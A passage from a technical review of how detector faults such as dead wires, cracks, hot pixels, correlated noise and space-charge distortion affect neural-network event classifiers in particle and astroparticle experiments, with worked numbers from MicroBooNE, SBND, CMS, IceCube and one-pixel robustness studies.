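The average loss over all tracks, including undamaged ones, is 20 wires for the first two arrangements and 22 for the central block. The loss is slightly higher for the block because more tracks cross the middle of the plane than its edges. A tester who described the fault only by the average share of missing signal would see little difference between the arrangements.

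Which arrangement does more harm depends on the classifier. A network that is unaffected by single-wire holes but misclassifies half of the shortened tracks would get 11% of events wrong because of the block and almost none because of the scattered wires. A network that treats every small hole as a break in the track would do far worse with scattered wires, because they affect every event. Analysts can also discard events that touch the block and keep the other 78%, which they can't do with scattered wires.

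### Finding signal around dead wires in ICARUS and SBND

Dead wires can also cause false signal, as Abratenko and colleagues found in their 2026 study of the networks that detect charge in ICARUS and SBND. These networks classify readout pixels rather than whole events, but later software keeps the waveform only where they have found signal, so any event classifier that runs afterward receives only those parts of the waveform.

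The conventional method applies a threshold to each wire separately and uses some rules about how particle tracks connect. The team replaced it with a separately trained neural network on each of the first two wire planes, where the two-sided pulses are hardest to find. Each network takes three images as input. One is the deconvolved signal on that plane, filtered to make charge stand out from noise. The other two contain only ones and zeros and mark coincidences between planes. The two-plane image has a one wherever this plane and at least one other have simultaneous signals, above three times the noise, on wires that cross. The three-plane image requires signals on all three planes, with a higher threshold of five times the noise on the plane being analysed.

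Coincidences help reject noise, which rarely appears on several planes at once, but they also spread the effect of a dead wire to other planes. A dead wire on the third plane cannot contribute to any three-plane coincidence, so it leaves gaps in the coincidence images for the first two planes, even where their own wires work. A tester who masks wires in one plane's finished images would have to recalculate the coincidences for the other planes to include this effect.

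In an ablation study, Abratenko and colleagues retrained the SBND network with only two of its three input images. This was the closest they came to testing the loss of a whole wire plane. They compared each retrained network with the full one by multiplying efficiency by purity for signal regions, meaning unbroken groups of signal pixels. Efficiency is roughly the share of true regions that the network found at least in part, and purity is roughly the share of claimed regions that contained some true signal. Leaving out the two-plane coincidences lowered the product by less than 1% on all three test samples: neutrino events with cosmic rays, single electron showers, and muons whose long pulses make them hard to find. Nearly everything in the three-plane image should also appear in the two-plane image, which may be why the network could do without the two-plane image. The filtered signal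 mattered most for the difficult muons, and the three-plane coincidences mattered more for showers. On ordinary neutrino events with cosmic rays, performance stayed good whichever image was missing.

The team retrained the network each time, so these results show how much information each image adds, not what would happen if a plane failed during running. Such a failure would blank the three-plane image and remove many of the coincidences in the two-plane image, so a network trained with both would receive inputs unlike any in its training data.

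For dead wires, the team compared a network trained on unaltered events with one whose training images had bands of wires masked at random. As an example, they ran both on a simulated SBND event with a band of dead wires. The network trained on unaltered events predicted signal regions inside the band, where there was no signal, while the one trained with masking predicted none there. Both gave reasonable predictions outside the band.

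This contrasts with the same study's tests of extra noise and low electron lifetime, where training on altered events was unnecessary. A plausible reason is that particles of different types, energies and directions already produce strong and weak signals, so a somewhat noisier or fainter image resembles something in the training sample, while an image with a sharp-edged empty band does not. The training procedure may also have contributed, because it penalised a missed signal pixel nine times as heavily as a false one, which would bias a network towards labelling uncertain pixels as signal.

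The harm a false signal region does depends on how much charge is in the part of the waveform it selects. If the dead wire's waveform is zero, there is no charge to keep. But deconvolution combines signals from up to ten wires on either side, so it may leave a little charge on a dead wire that has live neighbours. Later software could, in principle, turn this charge into a false hit. A false hit between an interaction point and a photon shower could help to fill the gap that identifies the photon.

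The study concludes that errors from unresponsive wires stay within the affected region. The example supports this, but it is only one event. The team gave no count of false regions over a larger sample and did not trace how the errors affected an event's assigned class. They also checked the method on real cosmic rays in SBND by comparing the charge measured on the three planes, and found no significant bias. That check used only tracks longer than 10 cm that the software had matched across all three planes, so it probably excluded tracks that a dead band had largely removed from one view.

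### Shower energy with a tenth of the wires missing

The older *Convolutional Neural Networks for Shower Energy Prediction* (Carloni, Kamp and colleagues, 2021) gives much fuller numbers, but for a regression task. Its networks estimate the energy of an electron shower, so their output is a number rather than a class. The results still show how well a network can make up for missing charge.

The team simulated 600,000 single-electron showers with energies up to 1,000 MeV and made three images of each, one per wire plane. They then placed groups of dead wires at random on planes the size of DUNE's, until 10% of each plane was dead. Most groups had fewer than 20 wires, and none had more than 70. They placed each shower at a random position in the detector and removed all the charge that fell on dead wires.

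The team compared two convolutional networks, an inception network and a residual network, with a simple linear fit that converts the total charge on the third plane into an energy. The inception network applies filters of several sizes side by side, and in the residual network each block of layers makes a small correction to its input. Both networks received all three images, the total charge on each plane, and three more images marking the dead wires. The team trained or fitted all three methods in the table on showers with dead wires.

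| Method | Error within which 68% of clean showers fall | Same, with dead wires | Error within which 95% fall, with dead wires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear fit | 1.99% | 8.9% | 53% |
| Inception network | 1.43% | 3.40% | 14.91% |
| Residual network | 1.52% | 3.15% | 18.49% |

The linear fit was extremely accurate for the one-third of showers that touched no dead wire on the third plane. It put 18.4% of showers within 0.5% of the true energy, compared with 15.9% and 15.5% for the two networks. But it badly underestimated the energies of showers that crossed a dense patch of dead wires, so a summary of typical errors alone would have hidden much of the networks' advantage.

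The comparison somewhat favors the networks because they had three views and a map of the dead wires, while the linear fit had one view and no map. A conventional method that used the other planes to fill in missing charge would have been a stronger baseline.

An experiment that supplies its network with a map of dead channels has to keep the map up to date. Carloni and colleagues gave networks trained with dead-wire maps blank maps, which wrongly indicated that every wire was working. These networks underestimated the energy by more than 20% in 14.9% and 16.6% of the showers with dead wires, compared with over 18% for networks trained only on clean showers, so most of the benefit was lost.

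Training on faulty showers also made the networks more likely to overestimate the energy of clean ones. Networks trained without dead wires overestimated about half of the clean showers' energies, as they should. The networks trained with dead wires and given maps overestimated 68.9% and 71.2% of them, although the errors were small. These networks seem to have learned to add a little energy whether or not any was missing.

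### Real failures at the Large Hadron Collider

Hardware failures in a running experiment can serve as unplanned fault tests. The classifiers most exposed to them at the Large Hadron Collider are jet taggers, which identify the kind of particle that started a jet. A bottom quark forms a particle that usually travels a few millimetres before it decays, so some of the jet's tracks slightly miss the collision point. A tagger uses these displaced tracks to identify bottom-quark jets, and the pixel layers closest to the beam measure the displacement best.

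Physicists had simulated such failures before the collider produced any physics data. For *Expected Performance of the ATLAS Experiment* (2009), the team at ATLAS, CMS's counterpart, switched off pixel modules in the simulation and ran several tagging algorithms that predate today's neural taggers. They set each algorithm to accept 60% of bottom-quark jets and measured its rejection, which is the number of light jets (those from lighter quarks or gluons) for each one the algorithm accepts. Losing two neighbouring staves (rows of modules parallel to the beam) in the innermost layer cut the rejection by 28–34%, while losing two in an outer layer cut it by 1–4%. A 34% drop means about 50% more light jets in the selected sample.

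The innermost layer mattered so much partly because the taggers required every track to have a hit there. Keeping the efficiency at 60% also made the effect larger. If the dead staves made a tenth of the bottom-quark jets impossible to tag, for example, the taggers would have to accept 67% of the rest. The looser threshold would let in more light jets, even far from the dead staves.

In June 2023, a fault in distributing the collider's clock signal disabled 27 barrel pixel modules in the third and fourth of CMS's four layers. Choi (2024), in *Run 3 detector performance and object reconstruction at CMS*, puts this at about 1.5% of the modules. The software normally starts a track from pixel hits in three or four layers (CMS, *Run 3 commissioning results of heavy-flavor jet tagging*, 2024). The dead modules in the two layers overlapped completely, so only two working layers remained in that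 sector and tracks could not be started this way there. If the dead modules had been at different angles in the two layers, at least three working layers would have remained everywhere. The dead sector covers about 23 degrees around the beam, on one side of the detector.

Choi reports that the measured energy of jets in the sector fell by up to 6%, and a correction specific to the sector brought it back to within 1% in most cases. The effect on electrons was small. Choi also found only small differences in the neural taggers' bottom-quark scores between data-taking periods. This is reassuring about the experiment as a whole but is weak evidence about the sector, for which neither Choi nor CMS gives a tagging efficiency. If jets were spread evenly, about 3% of them would point there, so halving the sector's efficiency from 70% to 35% would lower the average over the whole detector by only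 about one percentage point.

Another weakness of comparing periods is that other things change between them. CMS compared how far tracks missed the collision point in different periods and found the widest distribution in late 2022, after a water leak had forced the team to mask 491 crystals in an endcap calorimeter. Masked calorimeter crystals should not affect track displacement, so something else, perhaps the tracker alignment, was probably different too. A simulated fault test avoids this problem by using the same events with and without the fault.

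*Optimizing b-Jet Performance in the CMS High-Level Trigger with Run-3 Data* (2026) reports that ParticleNet, a neural tagger that helps decide which collisions to record, ran stably throughout 2024. But the modules had died in 2023, so the 2024 data include no period without the hole for comparison. The measurement would also tend to hide the hole's effect, because it gives the trigger tagger's efficiency as a function of the score from a later, more careful tagging of the same jet. If missing tracks lower both scores for a bottom-quark jet, that jet is compared with ordinary jets that also have low scores.

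CMS accounted for the pixel loss mainly by simulating separate samples for the periods before and after the failure, as Bruschini (2024) also describes for tracking studies. This should stop analysts from assuming the old efficiency for data taken after the failure, though it does not recover the lost tracks.

For calorimeter failures, the experiment has often discarded the affected events instead. In 2018, part of the hadron calorimeter, which measures the energy of particles such as protons and pions, stopped working for about 65% of that year's data. The analysis in *Search for dark matter produced in association with a Higgs boson* (2026) rejects events with a jet above a certain momentum in a region about 40 degrees wide. This rule can't catch a jet that goes completely undetected, which leaves the event's momentum unbalanced, as though an invisible particle had escaped. Dark matter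 would have the same signature, so the analysis also rejects events whose missing momentum is below 470 GeV and points towards the dead region. These cuts protect the measurement, but they also remove many of the events that could have shown how a jet tagger behaves in that region.

### Cracks

A crack is part of the detector's design, unlike a dead channel. *Missing transverse energy performance of the CMS detector* (2011) describes a gap of about 5 cm between the barrel and endcap calorimeters, which carries cooling, power cables and readout for the silicon detectors. LArTPCs built from several modules also have gaps, such as those between neighbouring wire frames. A particle that crosses a crack can lose signal in every view at once, so the missing part can't be filled in from other views as it can for a dead wire.

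The simulation normally includes the cracks between modules, so a classifier's training sample already contains events that cross them. However, the simulated cracks may differ from the real ones, for instance because the model leaves out some cables. CMS physicists checked this for missing momentum by selecting events in which it lay close to a jet that pointed at a crack or a masked channel, and comparing how often this happened in data and in simulation.

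Many analyses exclude cracks. *Measurement of the Higgs boson inclusive and differential fiducial production cross sections* (2022), for example, excludes electrons in a band about three degrees wide where the barrel and endcap calorimeters meet. Neutrino experiments are less able to do this because their events are rare and a long muon track may cross several modules.

None of the studies described here tests an event classifier by adding, widening or moving a crack. As a first test, a physicist could use the existing nominal sample to plot the classifier's efficiency against the distance between the interaction point and the nearest crack. A second sample, with the crack a few millimetres wider, would show how much an error in the modelled width matters. The physicist should make this second sample by changing the detector geometry and simulating the particles again, because blanking a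 strip of the finished image would leave out the particles' energy loss and scattering in the extra material.

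## Hot pixels and excess noise

Noise adds false signal, unlike dead channels and cracks, which remove true signal. Physicists use the word "noise" for at least four faults that look different in an image and need different remedies. A classifier may tolerate one and fail on another.

### Four faults called noise

A permanently hot pixel reports signal in every event. In a silicon tracker, it adds one bright dot in the same place each time. In a LArTPC image, a wire that constantly reports signal adds a stripe along the whole time axis. A threshold does not help if the false signal is as strong as a true one, but operators know where the pixel is and can mask it, as the CMS team did with 280 pixels in 2008. Masking removes little true signal when hot pixels are rare. If operators mask one pixel in 10,000, an event loses on average one in 10,000 of the pixels with true signal.

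Random isolated hits appear in different places in each event. Some come from electronic glitches and others from radioactive decays in the detector. A mask cannot remove them because their positions are unpredictable, and a threshold removes only the weak ones. Software can discard hits that have no neighbours or no matching hit in another view, but this also deletes some true signal, such as the small deposits that low-energy photons leave away from the main tracks.

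Gaussian noise affects every channel all the time, and a threshold removes nearly all of it. The number of false pixels that remain rises steeply with the noise level. The table gives the expected number in a 512-by-512 map, assuming the noise is independent from pixel to pixel and the threshold stays fixed when the noise rises.

| Threshold, in multiples of the normal noise | False pixels at normal noise | False pixels with 20% more noise |
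|---|---|---|
| 3 | 350 | 1,600 |
| 4 | 8 | 110 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 4 |

If the noise is Gaussian and the threshold stays at four times its original standard deviation, a 20% rise in noise produces about 14 times as many false pixels. A fault test should therefore report the number of false pixels above the threshold as well as the noise level.

Raising the threshold would remove false signals, but also weak true ones. *Design and performance of a 35-ton liquid argon time projection chamber* (2019), which describes a prototype for much larger detectors, reports noise of 3,040 to 4,560 electrons per channel in the detector's quieter state. An ideal muon track leaves about 16,000 electrons in front of one MicroBooNE wire. That signal would be only about 3.5 to 5 times the prototype's noise level, so a threshold of 5 times the noise would lose much of the track.

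Coherent noise usually comes from a power supply that neighbouring channels share. In MicroBooNE, Acciarri and colleagues traced the largest source of excess noise to voltage regulators, each serving a board of 192 channels. This noise was strongest below about 30 kHz, so each peak or trough lasted at least 17 microseconds, long enough for electrons to drift about 2 cm. In an image, the noise forms broad bands that cross many wires at once. A band across 48 adjacent wires is 14 cm long and can look like a blurred piece of track parallel to the wire plane.

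A threshold works poorly against noise shared between wires, because a fluctuation that exceeds it on one wire usually exceeds it on many. A mask would have to cover whole groups of working wires, so experiments subtract the noise instead. At each time sample, the software takes the median signal of a group of channels and subtracts it from every channel in the group. MicroBooNE used groups of 48 channels, and later suppressed most of the noise at its source by upgrading the boards.

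*First results on ProtoDUNE-SP liquid argon time projection chamber performance* (2020) describes the same method for a DUNE prototype at CERN. The method works because a track usually crosses only a few wires of a group at once. But charge from a track parallel to the wire plane reaches all of them together, so the median then contains the track's signal, which the software has to protect from being subtracted. Some coherent noise also remained where its pattern did not follow the boundaries between boards.

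Each ProtoDUNE-SP board reads 40 wires from each of the first two planes and 48 from the third, so noise from one regulator could reach all three planes at once. Where those wires cross, the noise might mimic the coincidences that Abratenko and colleagues use to identify true signal.

Some simulations omit coherent noise. *A deep-learning based raw waveform region-of-interest finder* (2021) subtracted it from real data but not from its simulated events, which contained none. A network trained on such events gets no examples of the noise that remains after subtraction, or of the damage that subtraction can do to a track.

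Some papers also use "noise" for random changes in the size of existing signals. In a test of what they call Gaussian per-wire noise, Carloni and colleagues multiplied the signal on each wire by a random factor with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A wire with no signal stays at zero, so this is a gain error. The error within which 68% of shower energies fell rose from 3.2% to 11.5% for the inception network, from 3.4% to 11.6% for the residual network and from 10.1% to 16.5% for the linear fit. Independent gain errors alone can hardly explain such large increases, because such errors of 10% on 50 wires with equal signals would change the total charge by only 1.4%.

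### Counting false hits

A 512-by-512 pixel map has 262,144 pixels, so a hot-pixel rate of one in 10,000 adds about 26 false hits. Their effect depends on how many pixels a typical event lights up. According to *Cosmic ray muon clustering for the MicroBooNE liquid argon time projection chamber* (2022), about 0.7% of the pixels in images from MicroBooNE's third plane are non-zero. In a 512-by-512 map, that would be about 1,800 lit pixels, and 26 false hits would raise that count by 1.4%.

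MicroBooNE's images contain many cosmic rays, which increase the number of lit pixels. If 0.09% of pixels were lit, as Adams and colleagues found in their simulated images, a map of the same size would have about 240 lit pixels, and 26 false hits would add 11%.

The balance of true to false pixels is worse in three dimensions. *Scalable Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that simulated LArTPC images have an average of 0.01% non-zero pixels. This figure is presumably for the three-dimensional images, since 0.01% of a 512-by-512 map would be only 26 pixels, or 8 cm of track. A three-dimensional image with 512 pixels on each side has 134 million pixels, of which about 13,400 would be lit. A false-hit rate of one in 10,000 would produce as many false pixels as true ones. *PILArNet* (2020), which describes a public set of similar images, explains that they are sparse because a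 track is locally a line, so the number of lit pixels grows much more slowly than the volume of the image.

The location of false hits can matter more than their number. The worst place may be the empty gap that identifies a photon. With 5 mm pixels, a 20 cm gap that is five pixels wide covers 40 × 5 = 200 pixels. If 26 false hits are placed at random, at least one lands in this gap in about 2% of events. A classifier could therefore be unaffected by false hits almost everywhere else and still confuse photons with electrons in that 2%.

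### How one bright value spreads through a network

In an ordinary convolution, a three-by-three filter combines each pixel with its eight neighbours, so one bright pixel changes nine values in the next layer. It can affect 25 values after two layers and 441 after ten. *Cosmic ray muon clustering* describes an alternative called a sparse submanifold convolution, which calculates an output only where the central pixel is lit. An isolated hot pixel then affects only its own position, because its neighbours are all empty, but a hot pixel that touches a track can still influence the track.

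Pooling shrinks an image by replacing each block of pixels with a single number. Suppose a track puts a value of 10 in eight pixels of an 8-by-8 block, and a hot pixel elsewhere in the block has a value of 100. Max pooling, which keeps the largest value, returns 100 instead of 10. Average pooling dilutes the hot pixel but still returns 2.8 instead of 1.25.

Software may also shrink the image before the network receives it. *SparsePixels* (2025), a study of small neutrino classifiers for programmable chips, summed pixels from MicroBooNE images to make 63-by-63 maps, then set every value below 700 to zero. Summing before applying the threshold makes the threshold much less effective against noise that all the summed pixels share. If a track crosses eight pixels of an 8-by-8 block, summing multiplies both the track's signal and independent noise by eight, so their ratio stays the same, but shared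 noise grows 64-fold. Acciarri and colleagues found that halving the resolution of their images clearly worsened particle classification even without a fault.

Normalisation can spread the effect of one hot pixel across the whole image. Suppose the software divides each image by its own standard deviation. In a 512-by-512 map with 1,800 pixels at a value of 1 and the rest at 0, one extra pixel at 100 raises the standard deviation from 0.08 to 0.21, so the division leaves every true pixel at about 40% of its usual value. Dividing by a constant calculated once from the training sample avoids this. Taking logarithms also helps, because $\ln(1+x)$ turns values of 1 and 100 into 0.7 and 4.6, leaving the hot pixel about seven times as bright as a true one instead of 100 times.

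A change to one pixel can spread widely through a network without changing the predicted class. Vargas and Su (2019), in *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack*, changed one pixel in small photographs and compared each layer of a residual network with and without the change. In one case where the class changed, the pixel strongly affected more than a quarter of the last layer's map. But it spread about as strongly in some cases where the class stayed the same. In one of these, the network's confidence in the correct class fell from 99% to 52%, and in another only from 100% to 99%. A tester therefore has to check the final scores, because the spread alone is a poor guide to how much they change.

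### IceCube's noise test

IceCube is a neutrino detector at the South Pole with 5,160 light sensors frozen into a cubic kilometre of ice. *A Convolutional Neural Network based Cascade Reconstruction for the IceCube Neutrino Observatory* (Abbasi, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) tests a network under extra noise. The network reconstructs the direction and energy of neutrinos rather than classifying events. It is used for neutrinos that produce cascades, which are particle showers so compact that IceCube records them as nearly spherical bursts of light. For each sensor, the network receives nine numbers, including the total charge and the time of the first pulse.

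The team compared the network with IceCube's standard method, a likelihood fit. The fit predicts how much light each sensor should record for a given position, direction and energy, then searches for the values that make the recorded light most probable. The team raised the simulated noise rate to 3, 6 and 11 times its normal level and measured the median angle between the true and reconstructed directions.

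At the highest noise level, the network's median angular error grew by a factor of up to 2.3, while that of the likelihood fit barely changed. An increase of this size would more than cancel the network's advantage, even at some high energies where it had started out twice as accurate. But these noise levels were hypothetical. IceCube's noise rate is stable and known to within a few percent, and changes of that size did not worsen the network's angular resolution.

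Abbasi and colleagues attribute the difference to the weight each method gives to bright sensors. The likelihood fit assumes that the light at each sensor follows a Poisson distribution, so the sensors with the most light dominate. In a simplified version, let $\mu_i$ be the number of photons expected from the cascade at sensor $i$, and $b$ the number expected from noise. The information about the direction $\theta$ is

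$$I(\theta) = \sum_i \frac{(\partial \mu_i / \partial \theta)^2}{\mu_i + b}$$

Suppose a bright sensor receives 200 photons on average and a dim one 0.5, and turning the cascade by one degree changes both numbers by 10%. Without noise, the two sensors contribute 2 and 0.005 to the sum. If noise adds an average of one photon to each, they contribute 1.99 and 0.0017. The dim sensor loses two-thirds of its information, but it contributed very little even without noise.

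The network seems to depend less on single sensors and more on the overall pattern of light, which noise disturbs everywhere. The scaling of its inputs may also contribute to its sensitivity to noise. The network receives the logarithm of one plus the charge, so one extra unit of charge raises the input from a dark sensor by 0.69, but from a sensor that already has 200 units by only 0.005. The team did not test the effect of this scaling separately. They found that the likelihood fit was more sensitive than the network to the loss of single bright sensors, which supports their explanation that the network depends more on the overall pattern.

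The likelihood fit was not more robust in general. When the team varied the optical properties of the ice, the fit's angular resolution changed by up to 24%, compared with about 5% for the network, whose training had included such variations.

The team also checked whether a serious mismatch between simulation and real data would go unnoticed. They trained a separate classifier to tell real events from simulated ones using the directions and energies the network reconstructed. Its AUC was 0.52 with the normal simulation, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, and rose to 0.72 with 1,000% extra noise. An error in the noise model large enough to spoil the directions would therefore probably show up in a comparison with real data.

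### One pixel in a galaxy image

Astronomers face a similar problem with camera defects. In *DeepAdversaries*, Ćiprijanović, Kafkes and colleagues (2021) tested two networks that sort simulated galaxy images into spirals, ellipticals and mergers. They changed one pixel in each 100-by-100-pixel, three-colour image to mimic detector errors, cosmic rays and damage from image compression.

The team chose the pixel using differential evolution, a search method that Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) had applied to photographs in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*. The search begins with many candidates, each with a position and a colour. In every round, it combines existing candidates into new ones and keeps a new one only if it raises the score of a wrong class more than its predecessor did. Su and colleagues used 400 candidates and up to 100 rounds, or up to about 40,000 trials per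 image. On a standard set of small photographs, they changed the predicted class of 23% to 35% of the images, depending on the network.

Ćiprijanović and colleagues ran the search on 150 galaxy images, allowing up to 80 rounds. With the larger network, ResNet18, it changed the predicted class of 136 images (91%), both with ordinary training and with domain adaptation.

Domain adaptation is a way of training a network to represent two kinds of data similarly. Here, the two kinds were clean images equivalent to ten years of observing and noisier ones equivalent to one year. The network received class labels only for the clean images, and an extra penalty in training discouraged differences between its internal representations of the two sets. (Stability training, a related idea, penalises changes in a network's output when noise is added to its input.)

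| Network and training | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, noisy images | Mean distance moved by changed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ordinary | 72% | 43% | 16.8 |
| ResNet18, domain adaptation | 82% | 66% | 38.1 |
| Smaller network, ordinary | 70% | 48% | 3.1 |
| Smaller network, domain adaptation | 69% | 57% | 4.1 |

The last column shows how far the one-pixel attack moved an image in the network's latent space. With domain adaptation, the distance for ResNet18 was 2.3 times as long, and the search needed more rounds to succeed. Ćiprijanović and colleagues interpret this as greater robustness. The extra rounds support this interpretation, but the distances are weaker evidence because the two trainings produce latent spaces with no common scale. The distance between clean and noisy versions of the same galaxy also grew, from 20.2 to 29.7, even though the network had become better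 at classifying the noisy ones.

The gain in accuracy on noisy images is more convincing, and more relevant to excess noise in a particle detector. Without domain adaptation, the errors were also lopsided. In a sample of galaxies the team plotted, ResNet18 wrongly classified 88% of the noisy images as mergers. A particle classifier that failed this way would fill one class with background, which would harm measurements of that class more than errors spread evenly over all classes.

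### Why a random hot pixel is different

A search succeeds if it finds even one harmful pixel, however rare such pixels are. Suppose that each event is a 512-by-512 map with a single patch of nine pixels, any one of which can change the predicted class. A thorough search will find the patch, and the tester will report that the classifier can be fooled on every event. But 26 hot pixels placed at random will hit the patch in only about 0.09% of events. Even then, the hot pixel would need a suitable brightness, which the search can choose.

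Vargas and Su took single-pixel changes that had fooled a network and applied them to randomly chosen pixels instead, where they very rarely succeeded. The same changes worked much more often on the eight pixels next to the original one. Weak spots therefore seem to be small regions rather than single pixels. This makes a random hot pixel somewhat more likely to fool the network, though still far less likely than the search results suggest.

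The galaxy study includes no comparable test with random pixels, so its 91% figure is not an estimate of how often a broken camera pixel would cause an error. The figure is also not an upper limit on the harm from real faults, because a detector may have dozens of hot pixels at once, or a whole noisy wire.

To estimate the risk from random hits, a tester has to place them at random. If none of 3,000 independent events changes class when random hits are added, the true rate of such changes is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. Permanently hot pixels must stay in the same positions across events, and a set that lies where many interactions begin could do much more damage than an average set.

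### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Few published tests from 2025 or 2026 seem to inject hot pixels or correlated noise into a particle classifier. Bhat and colleagues ran a related test with 20% more noise, but their network does not classify events. Classifiers built into pixel-detector chips have received more attention. Bileska and colleagues flipped input bits, and Shekar, Weiss and colleagues also studied non-ideal detector conditions in *Robustness of the smartpixels classifier for different simulated sensor geometries* (2025). *Characterization of a 28 nm smartpixels ASIC With On-Chip ML* (2025) describes ongoing work on retraining with measured noise, differences between pixel thresholds and shifting baselines.

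In *Low Frequency Noise Identification for the SuperCDMS Experiment using Convolutional Neural Networks*, Albakry, Alkhatib and colleagues (2026) use networks to identify noise, rather than adding noise as a simulated fault. SuperCDMS searched for dark matter with very cold germanium crystals. As its cooler wore out, vibrations produced pulses that closely resembled low-energy signals and varied in shape over time. Neither a threshold nor a fixed pulse template could reliably separate the two, and earlier cuts against this noise reduced signal efficiency near the energy threshold by about a factor of ten. The team trained convolutional networks to reject the noise while keeping more of the signal. Such a network needs its own fault test, because vibrations from a different cooler, or from the same one a month later, may produce pulses unlike those it was trained on.

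A physicist could test how a LArTPC event classifier responds to correlated noise without modeling the noise. Data that the detector records at random times contain little besides noise. The physicist would add the same simulated neutrino signals to these data from a quiet period and from a noisy one, run the usual noise subtraction on both copies, and then classify them. The recorded noise would keep its real correlations between wires, and the comparison would include the effect of any neutrino signal that the subtraction removed.

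## Space charge, charge loss and other distortions of true signals

Some faults make the detector record a true signal in the wrong place or with the wrong brightness. They are harder to notice than dead channels or hot pixels because the image still looks like an ordinary event.

### How slow ions bend the field

Every cosmic-ray muon that crosses a LArTPC frees electrons and leaves positive argon ions behind. The electric field pulls the electrons to the wires and the ions to the cathode, a negatively charged plate on the opposite side. Abratenko, Alrashed and colleagues (2020) put the speed of MicroBooNE's ions at about 4 mm per second in *Measurement of Space Charge Effects in the MicroBooNE LArTPC Using Cosmic Muons*. At that speed, an ion took more than ten minutes to cross the detector, while an electron took 2.3 milliseconds. MicroBooNE stood at the surface, where 20 to 30 muons crossed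 it during each 4.8-millisecond readout, so at any moment it held ions from more than a million muons.

A simplified model shows what this charge does to the field. Let $x$ be the distance from the wires, $L$ the full drift distance, $v$ the speed of the ions and $K$ the rate at which muons create positive charge in each cubic metre. The ions passing a point $x$ all formed between the wires and $x$, so their density grows towards the cathode:

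$$\rho(x) = \frac{K x}{v}$$

By Gauss's law, the field $E$ then grows towards the cathode too, at the rate $dE/dx = \rho/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permittivity of liquid argon. The power supply fixes the total voltage, so the average field stays at its nominal value $E_0$. Together, these conditions give

$$E(x) - E_0 = \frac{K}{2\varepsilon v}\left(x^2 - \frac{L^2}{3}\right)$$

In their simulation, Abratenko and colleagues used a charge density of 90 billionths of a coulomb per cubic metre at the cathode. With that value, the formula gives an electric field 11% too weak at the wires and 21% too strong at the cathode. Both figures are overestimates because the formula treats the detector as infinitely wide, whereas metal tubes around the sides of the real detector hold the voltage there close to its design value. The team's three-dimensional simulation gave distortions of 10–15%,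 and their measurement gave at most 10%.

Ions also move more slowly in a weaker field, so the relative distortion varies as $L^2/E_0^2$. Before MicroBooNE had published any data, *The MicroBooNE Experiment and the Impact of Space Charge Effects* (Mooney, 2015) predicted a distortion of about 5% at the design field of 500 volts per centimetre. The detector ran at 274 volts per centimetre, so by this rule the distortion should be 3.3 times as large, or about 17%. That is a little above the value from the later simulation, partly because more electrons and ions recombine in a weak field, leaving fewer ions to accumulate.

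### From a bent field to a bent track

Software converts an electron's arrival time into a distance by assuming a constant drift speed. The true speed depends on the electric field, though less than proportionally. According to the speed formula that Abratenko and colleagues fitted to data from MicroBooNE and ICARUS, a field 5% too weak slows the electrons by about 3.5%. If the field were that weak throughout the metre next to the wires, a deposit one metre from them would appear 3.6 cm too far away.

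Electrons that start near the cathode pass through the strong part of the field and then the weak part, and the two errors almost cancel, leaving a predicted shift of only 0.5 cm in the simulation. A straight track from the wires to the cathode therefore appears with its ends in about the right place along the drift direction and its middle bowed towards the cathode.

The ions also pull electrons sideways, towards the middle of the detector. A sideways field averaging 5% of the nominal field over the full drift moves an electron about 13 cm. The largest displacement in MicroBooNE's data was about 15 cm, or 50 times the wire spacing. Displacements were greatest near the cathode, where electrons have the farthest to drift.

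Sideways displacement can make a cosmic-ray muon look more like a neutrino event. Cosmic-ray muons enter through the detector's walls, whereas most neutrino interactions of interest begin inside. If a muon's recorded track starts 15 cm below the top of the detector, a selection that relies on distance from the walls may keep it. Dead channels can have the same effect. Near the top of MicroBooNE, dead wires on two planes overlap, so muons there appeared to start lower than space charge alone would explain.

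Displacement also changes brightness. When the recorded ends of a vertical track both move inwards, the same charge covers a shorter length, so the particle appears to lose more energy per centimetre.

Recombination causes a second, smaller change in brightness. Some of the freed electrons rejoin nearby ions before the field can separate them, and a weaker field allows more of them to do so. In the modified box model, which MicroBooNE uses, the share of electrons that escape is

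$$R = \frac{\ln(\alpha + \xi)}{\xi}, \qquad \xi = k\,\frac{dE_{\text{loss}}/dx}{E}$$

where $dE_{\text{loss}}/dx$ is the particle's energy loss per centimetre, and $\alpha$ and $k$ are constants measured in argon. For MicroBooNE's constants, a 10% stronger field yields about 2% more charge from a fast muon and about 5% more from a slow proton that loses 10 MeV per centimetre. The two kinds of track change by different amounts, so multiplying the whole image by one factor cannot undo the effect.

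### Mapping the distortion with cosmic rays

Cosmic-ray muons cause the space charge, but their tracks can also be used to measure the distortion it produces. Most of these muons cross the whole detector in nearly straight lines, so their entry and exit points show where the track should have been. Abratenko and colleagues built their correction map in four steps.

1. They worked out when each muon arrived, because its distance from the wires is ambiguous without a time. If a muon crosses only one of the four side faces, its other end must lie at the wires or at the cathode, which fixes the time. They also required a flash of light within one microsecond of it. The method was right for more than 97% of tracks.
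2. They took muons with one end at the wires, where electrons have no distance to drift and the position is therefore correct. The other end should lie on a side face, so its distance from that face gives the displacement.
3. For the cathode, they scaled the simulated displacements to match those measured at the top and bottom of the detector.
4. For the interior, they drew a straight line between the corrected ends of each track. One track is not enough, because a shift along its own length leaves no visible trace. They therefore used pairs of tracks that passed within 1 cm of each other, and compared the true crossing point with the recorded one.

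They then took the median displacement in each cube of about 10 cm and filled the gaps by interpolation. The map depends partly on simulation, especially near the wires. Muons also leave charge in a gap of about 5 cm between the wires' coverage and the metal tubes, which hides displacements smaller than about 4.5 cm. The team therefore had to use scaled simulated values for the side faces within a metre of the wires.

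On simulated events, where the true displacements are known, the map had a typical error of 3.8 mm vertically and about 1 mm in the other two directions. The team checked the map on real data with ultraviolet laser beams, which travel through the argon in straight lines. The correction straightened the recorded beams, but they remained more scattered than in simulation, as if each point had an extra random error of 4 mm. The laser is a good independent check, but the mirrors that steer it have limited movement, so it reaches only part of the detector.

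The correction also changed the brightness of tracks, measured as average energy loss per centimetre. For muons that stopped in the detector, the change was 1% in events recorded with the neutrino beam on and 4% in those recorded with it off. The beam-off muons are cosmic rays, which mostly travel downwards, so their tracks are squeezed more. After correction, errors of about 0.1% and 0.4% remained. Without it, the data would contain a small false difference between neutrino muons and cosmic-ray muons, which a classifier might learn to use.

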